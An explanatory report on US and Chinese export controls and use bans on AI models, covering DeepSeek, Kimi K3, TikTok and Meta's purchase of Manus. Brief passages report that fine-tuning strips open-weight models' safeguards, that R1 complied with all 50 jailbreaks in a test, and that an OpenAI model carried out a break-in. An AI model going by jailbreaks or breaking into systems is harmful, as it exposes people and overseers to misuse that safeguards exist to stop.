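# Export controls and use restrictions on Chinese AI models, and how they escalate tension between China and the United States

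## Open-weight models, the laws that restrict them, and what escalation means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text and code. Its abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The leading American developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly keep their weights private and sell access to models that run on their own servers. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone can download these open-weight models and, with enough hardware, run them without the developer's help.

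A government imposes an export restriction when it limits the transfer of its own models or AI technology abroad, and a use restriction when it limits the use of foreign models on its territory or by its agencies. In 2026 the United States barred DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies and weighed limits on private companies that use Chinese models. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

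One explanation for such rules is that they are prompted by a capability jump, a model release that changes officials' view of how close a rival is or what its models can do. A state may then restrict exports of its own models because it decides they have become too valuable to share with a rival that is catching up. Or it may restrict the use of the rival's models because it decides they are now good enough to displace domestic ones or to carry hidden dangers into domestic companies.

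Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 illustrates the use-restriction path. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi's rise had revived efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. The export-restriction path is harder to isolate, because a state's own firms can also produce something worth guarding. China's October draft followed both powerful new American models and Kimi K3, so officials could have written it to protect a Chinese strength or because an American one alarmed them.

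### Apps, APIs and downloaded weights

When a person types a question into DeepSeek's phone app, or a company's software sends one through an application programming interface (API), the text travels over the internet to the provider's servers. The model runs there and returns an answer, and the weights never leave the provider. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, describes this as the traditional arrangement at the frontier American labs and contrasts it with open weights, which users can run directly.

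A user who downloads the weights copies a very large file onto a machine they own or rent, and neither questions nor answers have to leave that machine. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* gives this privacy as one reason American companies have adopted Chinese models, though they then pay for the processors, electricity and maintenance themselves. An American cloud company can also download Chinese weights and sell API access to them from an American data centre, so that no data has to go to China.

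A state can cut off an app or an API because somebody has to keep providing it. The provider's own government can restrict the provider directly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The user's government can restrict intermediaries such as app stores and payment companies. According to Tom's Hardware, an individual can get past a block on DeepSeek's website with a virtual private network, but limits on app availability and payment remain effective.

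Users can keep running a model without its provider once they have downloaded the weights. Open weights are available from public repositories such as Hugging Face, an American company, and from independent file-sharing networks. A company can run them in a data centre with no internet connection, where a regulator has little chance of seeing which model it uses. Companies also fine-tune the models they download (train them further on their own data), quantise them (store the numbers less precisely, so that the models need less hardware) or distil them (train another model on their outputs). Tom's Hardware points out that after enough of these changes, it is difficult to say where the foreign model ends and a domestic one begins. An Atlantic Council commentary asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or to a derivative on a server in Europe.

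The developer's own state also has trouble restricting open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall these models after release and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. An export restriction on weights can therefore work only before publication.

A ban can still limit the use of these models. A bank with lawyers and auditors will mostly comply, even if its engineers could evade the ban undetected. Hobbyists might not, but few of them own hardware that can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A ban can also keep later versions out of companies that comply, and old copies soon lose much of their value because the field moves so fast.

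The Chinese draft closely follows the distinction between services and files. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, the proposed restrictions would not cover overseas access through APIs, websites and apps, even where the service runs on a controlled model. They would cover transferring the technology or deploying it on servers abroad. ChinaTechNews adds that the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases, a simplified kind meant to be granted almost as soon as the developer applies. Beijing would thus keep some control over the release of files, which it cannot reverse, while leaving services unrestricted because it can still shut them off later. American officials who worry about data are more concerned about services, because a Chinese app sends Americans' text to a Chinese company, while weights on an American server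 need not.

### What American law can reach

Most of the American instruments do not regulate what private citizens download. The simplest is the procurement ban, which stops government agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from buying or using a product. Lowe's *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking* reviews the main lists and their limits. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) maintains one of them, the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. Since June 2026 the department may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that contain their components. On 8 June 2026 it added Alibaba and Baidu, which both publish open-weight models. A defence supplier whose product runs on Alibaba's Qwen may therefore have to ask whether a set of weights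 is a component.

Supply-chain exclusion orders apply more broadly across the government and the organizations it funds. Under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies, evaluates technology for security risks. Its evaluations can lead to orders that require agencies, contractors and grant recipients to remove a product or stop buying it. A contractor that finds a banned product anywhere in its supply chain has three business days to report it. The first public order came only in September 2025. Lowe writes that the law does not cover companies that take no federal money, or state and local systems without federal funding.

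In 2024 Congress passed a separate law for apps, which prohibits app stores and hosting companies from distributing certain applications that a foreign adversary controls. It names TikTok and its parent ByteDance as the first targets. The law covers public-facing applications with many users, but not software that businesses sell to one another. DeepSeek's phone app would be a more plausible target than its API, and its weights would hardly be a target at all.

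### Why the Entity List fits downloads badly

The Entity List, which often comes up in the debate about Chinese AI labs, is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on it. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

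If Commerce added DeepSeek to the Entity List, an American company would need a licence to send it a chip or unpublished technical know-how that fell under the US export rules. Such applications usually face a presumption of denial. An American engineer who downloaded DeepSeek's weights, however, would be importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs the list, says in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) that it has no jurisdiction over imports and that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed firm.

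The export rules also leave a gap for published software. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), unclassified software is "published" if anyone can get it and there are no restrictions on passing it on. Published software is generally outside the export rules. It therefore seems that an American may improve a Chinese model and post the result for everyone, even if the listed lab then downloads it.

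A listing would matter more for API access. A programmer who pastes an employer's unpublished source code into a prompt sends that code to the provider. If the provider is on the list and the code falls under the export rules, the programmer may have exported it without a licence. Paying the provider is a smaller problem, since BIS says the rules do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers to listed firms.

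Companies already use this gap. Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker, has been on the list since 2022, but Lowe reports that Apple is looking to use its memory chips. A second Just Security article says that two major AI coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated models from Zhipu, which has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure in 2026 to analyse a break-in by an OpenAI model.

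A source close to the administration told Axios that listing the Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access without a licence. This is legally wrong, at least for downloads, but corporate lawyers may still advise against using the labs' models, because BIS treats dealings of any kind with a listed firm as a "red flag" and recommends caution. Just Security calls the idea of export controls on imports "puzzling", but it mostly makes sense if the aim is to frighten buyers.

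### The Commerce Department's power over foreign technology

The Commerce Department has a better-suited power under Executive Order 13873, from May 2019, which lets the Secretary prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from a "foreign adversary". The eCFR's *§ 791.2 Definitions* covers software and cloud services, and it applies to acquisition, installation and use as well as importation, which includes electronic transmission. It also covers any company headquartered in an adversary country, wherever that company does business. The 2021 version of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *15 CFR part 7*, already covered software for AI and machine learning. Under these definitions, an American company's download of Kimi K3 could be a transaction that Commerce may forbid, if the Secretary, after consulting other agency heads, finds the kind of security risk that the order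 describes.

Commerce used the power in June 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It barred the company from selling to Americans and, a few months later, from sending them updates, but it did not penalise people who kept using the copies they had. The same approach would have less effect on a Chinese model, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, while downloaded weights keep working just as well.

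The order also has legal limits. It rests on an emergency-powers statute, and the passage quoted in the Federal Register (2024) ties the power to property in which a foreign country or its national has an interest. A Chinese firm plainly has an interest in the subscriptions it sells. It is less clear whether the firm keeps an interest in a free copy on an American's disk, although its copyright is an obvious candidate. The statute also does not allow the government to regulate "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they blocked orders against TikTok. How the exception would apply to model weights is unsettled.

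Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment's protection of speech likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they argue that restricting open release or API access would be a prior restraint, a government block on speech before it is published, which American courts seldom allow. Vagle considers the status of weights unclear but would still build speech protections into any licensing system.

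### What Chinese law can reach

China's main instrument for controlling AI models is the Foreign Trade Law, which predates them. It lets the state restrict or prohibit technology exports on grounds that include national security, and under it the commerce and science ministries keep a technology export catalogue. Technologies listed as prohibited cannot be exported. Restricted technologies need a licence. The exporter must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before negotiating in substance with a foreign buyer, then apply for the licence once there is a contract. Technology outside the catalogue can be exported freely, though the exporter registers the contract. The October draft would add 14 prohibited and 26 restricted entries across AI, solar power and biomedicine, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026).

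The catalogue is better suited to controlling open weights than the Entity List is. It covers technologies rather than firms, so it applies to every Chinese exporter, and it can require developers to get permission before they publish. However, it cannot control models that Chinese firms have already released.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use goods, technology and services. Dual-use items are those with both civilian and military uses. Beijing can put items on a control list, impose temporary controls on unlisted ones for up to two years, and blacklist particular foreign buyers. Article 48 allows it to retaliate with reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security and interests.

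Since 2020, MOFCOM has also had an unreliable entity list for foreign companies that endanger China's interests or that cut off Chinese firms in breach of normal market practice. The penalties are wider than those of the similarly named American Entity List: the ministry can bar a company from importing from or exporting to China, investing there, and sending staff there. The more business a company does in China, the more these penalties hurt, so they would harm Apple badly, and much more than Anthropic or OpenAI, which do not offer their models there.

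China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 targets the people and organisations behind foreign measures against China. The government can refuse them visas, freeze their assets in China and forbid Chinese parties to deal with them. The law also bars companies from carrying out foreign "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese firms, and lets the injured firm sue. A multinational that dropped a Chinese model on Washington's orders could, in principle, be sued for it in a Chinese court.

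Chinese legal writing tends to describe this body of law as a defence. In a 2025 article translated by Cowhig (2026), Shi Ruowen and He Qisheng of Peking University present Chinese measures as a response to the reach of American export law beyond American territory. But China also restricts foreign AI at home, for reasons that have little to do with American export law. According to Just Security, any developer, Chinese or foreign, must submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration and show that it passes the state's content controls before offering it to the Chinese public.

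### How to recognise escalation

Escalation here means a sequence in which each side responds to the other's measure with one that is stronger, wider or harder to reverse. Outsiders can look for three signs of it.

Escalation can mean that one measure answers another. The best evidence of this is an official text that names the earlier measure or invokes a retaliation clause such as Article 48. Close timing is weaker evidence, and a commentator's claim is weaker still. Token Runner calls the October draft China's "answer" to American chip controls, but those controls took effect on 7 October 2022, four years earlier. ChinaTechNews attributes the draft to Beijing's concerns about misuse and keeping AI under human control. Those stated reasons could be a cover, though, and a four-year-old grievance could still be a motive. It also matters whether a measure responds to a government or to companies.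 Tech Policy Press describes the American proposals of summer 2026 as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. If so, Washington was responding to what it believed Chinese companies had done rather than to a Chinese law.

Growth in a rule's strength or scope is easier to observe. A rule may spread from agencies to their contractors and then to private firms, or from one developer to all developers of the same nationality. A licence requirement may also become a prohibition. On its own, such growth shows only that a government has become stricter.

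The remaining sign of escalation is that measures become harder to reverse. An agency can withdraw a memo in a day, and a draft that is still open for comment is easy to drop, but repealing a statute takes another vote of Congress. Some effects also outlast the rule that caused them. For example, a company that has rebuilt its products around a different model may not switch back when a ban ends.

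A country can also reply in a different field, which is known as linkage. China could answer a ban on its models with controls on minerals, and an observer who looked only at AI rules would miss it. Linkage is hard to establish, though, because the two countries restrict each other's trade so often that almost any measure could be read as a reply to a recent one.

The main rival explanation is that each government is doing what it would have done anyway. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (July 2026) noted that both had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. He expected Washington to put Chinese companies on the Entity List to protect investment in American frontier models, while Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI. The two plans surfaced together, but each has a domestic reason that does not depend on the other plan.

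The timing of the proposals helps to separate the two explanations. According to Axios, in 2025 the administration considered adding Chinese labs to the Entity List, issuing an intelligence advisory against their models, and signing an executive order that would have made American companies liable for the security of Chinese models they host. That summer, Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Officials who feared the measures would hurt innovation blocked all of them. Kimi K3 therefore cannot have prompted the original proposals, though it may well have revived them. Axios also cites new fears about cybersecurity and the departure of advisers who had opposed a ban.

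Measures that a government holds back are also evidence, though a list of adopted rules omits them. The Entity List entry for DeepSeek that the panel approved in June is one example. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage that use without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. Such restraint is hard to classify because it interrupts the sequence, yet officials who hold back for fear of Beijing's reaction evidently believe that a stronger measure would draw a reply.

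## China's technology export list and the sales of TikTok and Manus

American and Chinese restrictions first conflicted over an AI product, TikTok, in August 2020. TikTok is a short-video app whose Chinese parent company, ByteDance, uses a recommendation algorithm to choose which videos each person sees. American lawmakers argued that Beijing could force ByteDance to hand over data on millions of American users. ByteDance replied that TikTok was based offshore, so it was not subject to Chinese law, according to Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020).

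President Trump issued two orders that month. On 6 August he moved to prohibit transactions with ByteDance in the United States, and on 14 August he gave the company 90 days to sell TikTok's American business. The second order followed a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which checks foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* explains that the committee reexamined ByteDance's 2017 purchase of Musical.ly, an American app that became part of TikTok. ByteDance was soon in talks with Microsoft, which had teamed up with Walmart, and with a group led by Oracle.

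On 28 August, China's commerce and science ministries published the first revision of the technology export catalogue in twelve years. The official list of changes, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), adds five items to the information processing entry in the restricted part of the catalogue. Item 21 reads, in full, "personalised information push service technology based on data analysis". It contains no technical threshold or company name. Item 18 covers AI interfaces such as speech recognition. ByteDance now needed a licence to export either kind of technology.

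The next day the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who said that items 18 and 21 on the list might cover ByteDance's technology. Cui reasoned that TikTok would still need ByteDance's algorithms after a sale, so ByteDance would have to sell or license them to the buyer, and either would be an export. He suggested that the company consider suspending its sale talks. On 30 August ByteDance said on Toutiao, its own news app, that it would "strictly comply" with the changes, as Chen reported in *ByteDance to comply with China's latest tech export rules, complicating TikTok sale*.

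### How a licence requirement can block a sale

Chinese officials can use the catalogue to stop the sale of a company if the buyer needs technology listed in it, even though the catalogue gives them no authority over who owns the company.

Chinese regulations define a technology export as any transfer out of China through trade, investment or economic cooperation. This includes patent licences, trade secrets and technical services, according to a guide to the 2020 revision by the lawyers Jing, Li and colleagues. Ren, Huo and colleagues (2020) write in *China Amended its Technology Export Catalogue* that transfers between a parent company and its subsidiary also count. ByteDance therefore could not have avoided the rule by first moving the algorithm from China to a foreign affiliate.

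The commerce department of the seller's province handles both steps of licensing. The seller needs a letter of intent before substantive talks, and the department has 30 working days to decide whether to grant it. Once there is a contract, the department has another 15 working days to decide on the licence. The contract takes effect only when the department issues the licence.

Officials can refuse at either stage, and in TikTok's case they could also have jeopardised the deal just by being slow. The catalogue changed two weeks into Trump's 90 days, leaving about eleven weeks. If officials had used all 45 working days, or nine weeks, ByteDance and its buyer would have had about two weeks to agree on a contract. According to Ren and colleagues, a company that goes ahead without a licence can lose its gains from the deal and be fined up to five times their value. Serious cases can lead to prosecution.

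A buyer could have acquired TikTok's brand and users without the algorithm, but it would have had to build its own recommendation system and risk users noticing the difference. That would have made the business worth less. *Brief Analysis of China's Technology Export Management System*, written by the Chinese law firm Han Kun in September 2020, describes how companies usually renegotiate the price or reconsider the whole deal when the technology part of an acquisition falls through.

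The veto was less certain in practice than the rules suggested. According to Han Kun, the regulations did not specify whether an acquisition needed prior approval if restricted technology was only one part of it. Companies commonly applied for the licence only after reaching a final agreement, because it is hard to know what technology a deal will include before negotiating it. Ren and colleagues were stricter, advising companies already in talks over newly listed technology to suspend them and apply. A company that is refused a licence can also challenge the decision in a Chinese court, though ByteDance would be unlikely to do so over TikTok.

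### Was the 2020 listing retaliation?

On 3 September 2020 Gao Feng, the spokesman for China's commerce ministry, called the revision of the technology export list a routine adjustment that targeted no specific company and was unrelated to TikTok, as Zhong (2020) reported in *'No bias in tech export curbs'*, an article in the state-run China Daily.

There is good evidence for this account. The ministry began consulting on a revision in July 2018, two years before Trump's orders, and most of the changes had nothing to do with apps. The revision affected 53 entries. The ministries dropped nine of them, including controls on the production of caffeine and vitamins, and added 23 restricted entries, including ones on cashmere goats, wind tunnels, drones and aerospace bearings. Han Kun called the revision "a long-planned project" and warned against reading too much into it.

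The ministries had worked on the revision for two years, but they may still have timed its release, which came two weeks after the order to sell. Linklaters' *New Friday after-work drink* noted that some of the changes had long been in draft, but that the new items and the sudden release led some market watchers to suspect that the dispute had sped up the revision. The Xinhua article that followed makes a coincidence harder to believe. The New York Times, quoted in The China Project's *Beijing threatens to yank TikTok out of Trump's reach*, described the list and the article as a "bureaucratic two-step". Caixin, a Chinese publication, called the update one of China's first major pushbacks beyond words of protest.

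If item 21 was already in the 2018 draft, the ministries decided only when to issue it. The case for retaliation is much stronger if they added it in the summer of 2020. White & Case's *China expands export controls on certain technologies* traces the 2020 amendments to the 2018 draft and the public comments on it, while Linklaters mentions new items without identifying them, so neither account establishes when item 21 was added.

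The ministries most likely had a broad revision nearly ready and released it when it would complicate the sale. Even in the China Daily article, the trade scholar Xue Rongjiu said that the new catalogue reflected concern about security and rising protectionism, which makes the revision sound less routine than Gao described it. Still, the ministries did not cite the American orders, and Gao denied any connection, so the only evidence for retaliation is the timing and a newspaper interview. If the revision was retaliation, it was milder than Trump's order that ByteDance sell, because it only required the company to ask permission, which the ministries could grant.

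### How the TikTok dispute ended

The licence requirement was one of several obstacles to a sale in 2020. American judges blocked orders against TikTok that year, which greatly reduced the pressure on ByteDance to sell, and the White House revoked the 6 August order in June 2021. It is therefore impossible to say how much of the delay the catalogue caused.

Congress then banned TikTok from federal government devices in 2022. In 2024 it passed a law on apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or leave the market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, citing the large amount of data TikTok held on roughly 170 million American users.

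The final ownership deal set up a joint venture for the American business on 22 January 2026. According to Chambers, American investors hold a majority and ByteDance kept 19.9%. These shareholdings don't establish who controls the recommendation algorithm, because a joint venture can own one, license it from ByteDance or build a new one. While item 21 remained in force, ByteDance would have needed Beijing's approval to sell or license the technology from China, but an American team writing its own software would not. The deal could therefore satisfy an American ownership rule while Beijing kept a say over the technology.

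### Meta's purchase of Manus

Unlike TikTok's owner, the founders of Manus wanted to sell, and no American restriction forced them to. Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans a task and uses software tools to carry it out. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, built the early version. A related company in Singapore later became its official developer, and Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. Chinese state media and commentators celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

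In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and most of its China-based employees to Singapore. On 29 December it announced it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Press estimates of the price ranged from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but the companies never disclosed it. O'Melveny reports that the deal closed that month, so Chinese officials were dealing with a completed sale between an American buyer and a Singaporean company.

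On 8 January 2026, MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong said the ministry and other departments would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law, and he mentioned the rules on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment (Xinhua, *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus*, 2026). The export question mostly concerned what happened before the sale. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* cites a Financial Times report that officials were assessing whether Manus had needed a licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell to Meta. Cui Fan, the professor whom Xinhua had quoted on TikTok, had already called for an investigation on his personal blog.

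Geopolitechs thought China might not penalise Manus, since the company seemed to have left the country completely. Meta expected a good result and said in March that the deal met all legal requirements (Quartz, 2026). The same month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for the time being. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of this.

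On 27 April 2026, an office at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw from it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The office's one-sentence announcement gave no reasons. O'Melveny notes that this was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed deal.

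So the legal basis was the security review, not the technology export catalogue. The review rules took effect in 2021 and cover foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. They apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. If the office finds a threat to national security, it can prohibit the investment or, if the investment has already been made, order the parties to restore the situation that existed before it.

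It is less clear why a Singaporean company counted as an investment in China. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing in Chambers points out that the office referred to the "Manus project" and not to any company. The lawyer infers that the office saw one continuous project that had begun in Beijing and kept the same team and technology, wherever it was registered. This reading is plausible, but the office never specified which people, data or technology in China gave it jurisdiction, so other founders who want to move abroad don't have much guidance.

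The catalogue was poorly suited to the Manus sale. O'Melveny argues that export controls do not allow the government to reverse a change of ownership. The controls also may not have covered Manus. The current catalogue limits its controls on speech technology and AI interfaces to products designed for Chinese and China's minority languages, and Chambers finds no public evidence that Manus's technology falls under that entry. China's Ministry of Commerce has since started to close the ownership gap. Its notice accompanying the October 2026 draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also requires exporters to register a change that puts a listed technology's owner or controller in foreign hands.

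Export concerns could still have been a motive. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) thinks that officials worried about losing AI technology developed in China, about data and skilled staff moving abroad, and about a restructuring that looked like an attempt to escape Chinese rules. He thinks the most important reason was perhaps China's wish to protect its position in AI. O'Melveny also points to tighter American controls on chips and on investment in China. The office mentioned none of these reasons, and it blocked a purchase by a company, so the order is weak evidence that China was responding to Washington.

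The security review is also harder to fight than a refused export licence, because the parties cannot appeal or sue. Meta had already integrated Manus's operations, which made the order awkward to carry out, and its engineers presumably still know what they learned from Manus. In June, early investors including HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering whether to become a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta and would operate independently again. It would delete some of the data from its months under Meta, and users would have to back up and restore their own data.

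### Case-by-case control and bargaining

In both cases Chinese authorities intervened against particular transactions and left the rest of the industry alone. Item 21 was one entry in a long catalogue, and it allowed exports with permission. The Manus order applied to one company. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by the state-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, denied that AI companies could no longer go abroad but called the decision unusual in its timing and force. Geopolitechs read MOFCOM's January statement as a similar attempt to keep advanced AI in China without frightening away the people who build it.

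China's security review is broader than its export list. Item 21 of the list names a kind of technology, so a company can look it up and apply for a licence. The security review covers "key technologies" and indirect investment, and officials decide what those terms mean after they have seen the deal. Its use has been selective so far, but a founder in Singapore with former colleagues in Beijing cannot be sure that this will continue. O'Melveny expects the Manus order to discourage other foreign purchases of AI companies with Chinese origins.

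This discretion is useful in negotiations because officials can grant, delay or refuse a licence without changing any law. In 2020 they also did not have to commit themselves publicly. A translator's note in CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* argues that Xinhua quoted a professor rather than an official because Beijing had not made a final decision and wanted to keep the option of allowing the TikTok sale.

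Some observers also saw the Manus order as a bargaining chip because it came weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. This explanation is less convincing, because a final order to undo a deal gives Beijing less to offer than a pending application does. Manus was still separating from Meta in August, so if Beijing ever offered to relent, the offer led to no agreement. Beijing had more room to bargain during the review, between January and April. The rules let officials approve an investment with conditions, and Chambers infers that the order probably followed failed talks, in which either the companies did not persuade officials that the deal was safe or the two sides could not agree on conditions. But those talks would have been with Meta and Manus, not with the American government.

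## DeepSeek and the bans on government use in the United States

TikTok and Manus both had buyers, so the United States and China could act by forcing or forbidding a sale. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company set up by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, was not for sale. On 20 January 2025 it released a model, R1, and let anyone download the weights, use them commercially and train other models on its outputs. R1 was also free to use on DeepSeek's website and in its phone app, which within days became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

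R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This helps most with mathematics and code. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. It reported a score of 79.2% for o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had fully released only a month earlier. DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price for API access.

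The reported cost of training caused as much surprise as the scores. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, put the final training run at 2.788 million hours of processor time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure was for V3 and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the processors, but many people took it as the full cost of R1. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000.

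On 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell 17% as investors wondered whether AI companies would need fewer of its chips than expected. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. President Trump said R1 was a wake-up call for American industry.

American officials had another reason to see R1 as a capability jump. Since October 2022, they had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, partly to keep Chinese developers behind. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within those limits. The Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling the H800 to China a year after the first restrictions. Either the controls had come too late, or Chinese engineers could do more with weaker chips than Washington had assumed. A House committee on the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek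 a "profound threat" and asked Congress to improve export controls and address the risks of Chinese models, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank.

R1 also increased the use of Chinese models. By September 2025, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had grown nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Some of the new users were almost certainly public employees, whose devices were the easiest for a government to control.

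### Government phones and laptops

Within a month of R1's release, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on state devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills that would also cover other Chinese models.

Virginia's governor signed *EO 46* on 11 February 2025. The order prohibits state employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's applications on equipment that the state owns or leases. Anyone who already had one on a government device had until the next day to delete it. The order also prohibits everyone, including visitors using their own phones, from using the applications over the state's wireless networks.

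The governor of Virginia's reasons for banning DeepSeek included possible access to user data by the Chinese government, and studies that had found unencrypted data transmission and a failure to block harmful prompts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. The finding about harmful prompts probably came from researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, who tested R1 with 50 common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1 complied with every one, Fortune (2025) reported. Jailbreaks are a weak reason to take a chatbot away from a clerk who drafts letters with it, because they endanger the public only if the user wants something harmful. Unencrypted transmission is a stronger reason, because it could expose those letters to anyone watching the network.

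Virginia's order also applies more clearly to an app than to a set of weights. If an American company built DeepSeek's weights into its own software and sold it to the state, the company could argue that DeepSeek had not developed the application.

Some of the early federal "bans" were less specific to DeepSeek than they sounded. FDD lists the Navy and NASA among the agencies that moved to prohibit it. The Navy warned its personnel about DeepSeek in January 2025, but it later clarified that the warning reflected existing limits on using any publicly accessible generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The House of Representatives also banned an American product, Microsoft's Copilot, in April 2024 because congressional data might reach unapproved cloud services. In September 2025,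 it announced that it would introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections. DeepSeek would find it harder to regain access this way, because a contract cannot exempt it from Chinese law.

Members of Congress proposed wider bans in 2025. One Senate bill would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek from executive agencies. The bill covered the app and any successor service from High-Flyer or a company it owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June, would have limited federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. By then Australia, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries had issued their own bans or warnings for government users.

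That December, Congress enacted narrower bans in the defence law for fiscal 2026. One section bans the DeepSeek application and any successor from the national security systems of the intelligence agencies, including systems that contractors run for them. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removal, and it allows exceptions for national security and research if the agency limits the risk, according to a summary by ETO, a Georgetown University group that catalogues AI laws. Another section requires the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The law left civilian agencies without a common rule.

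### Official tests of DeepSeek's models

The American government's main public evidence on DeepSeek's models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.

In September 2025 CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of calling the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore describe the weights and do not cover where a user's data goes.

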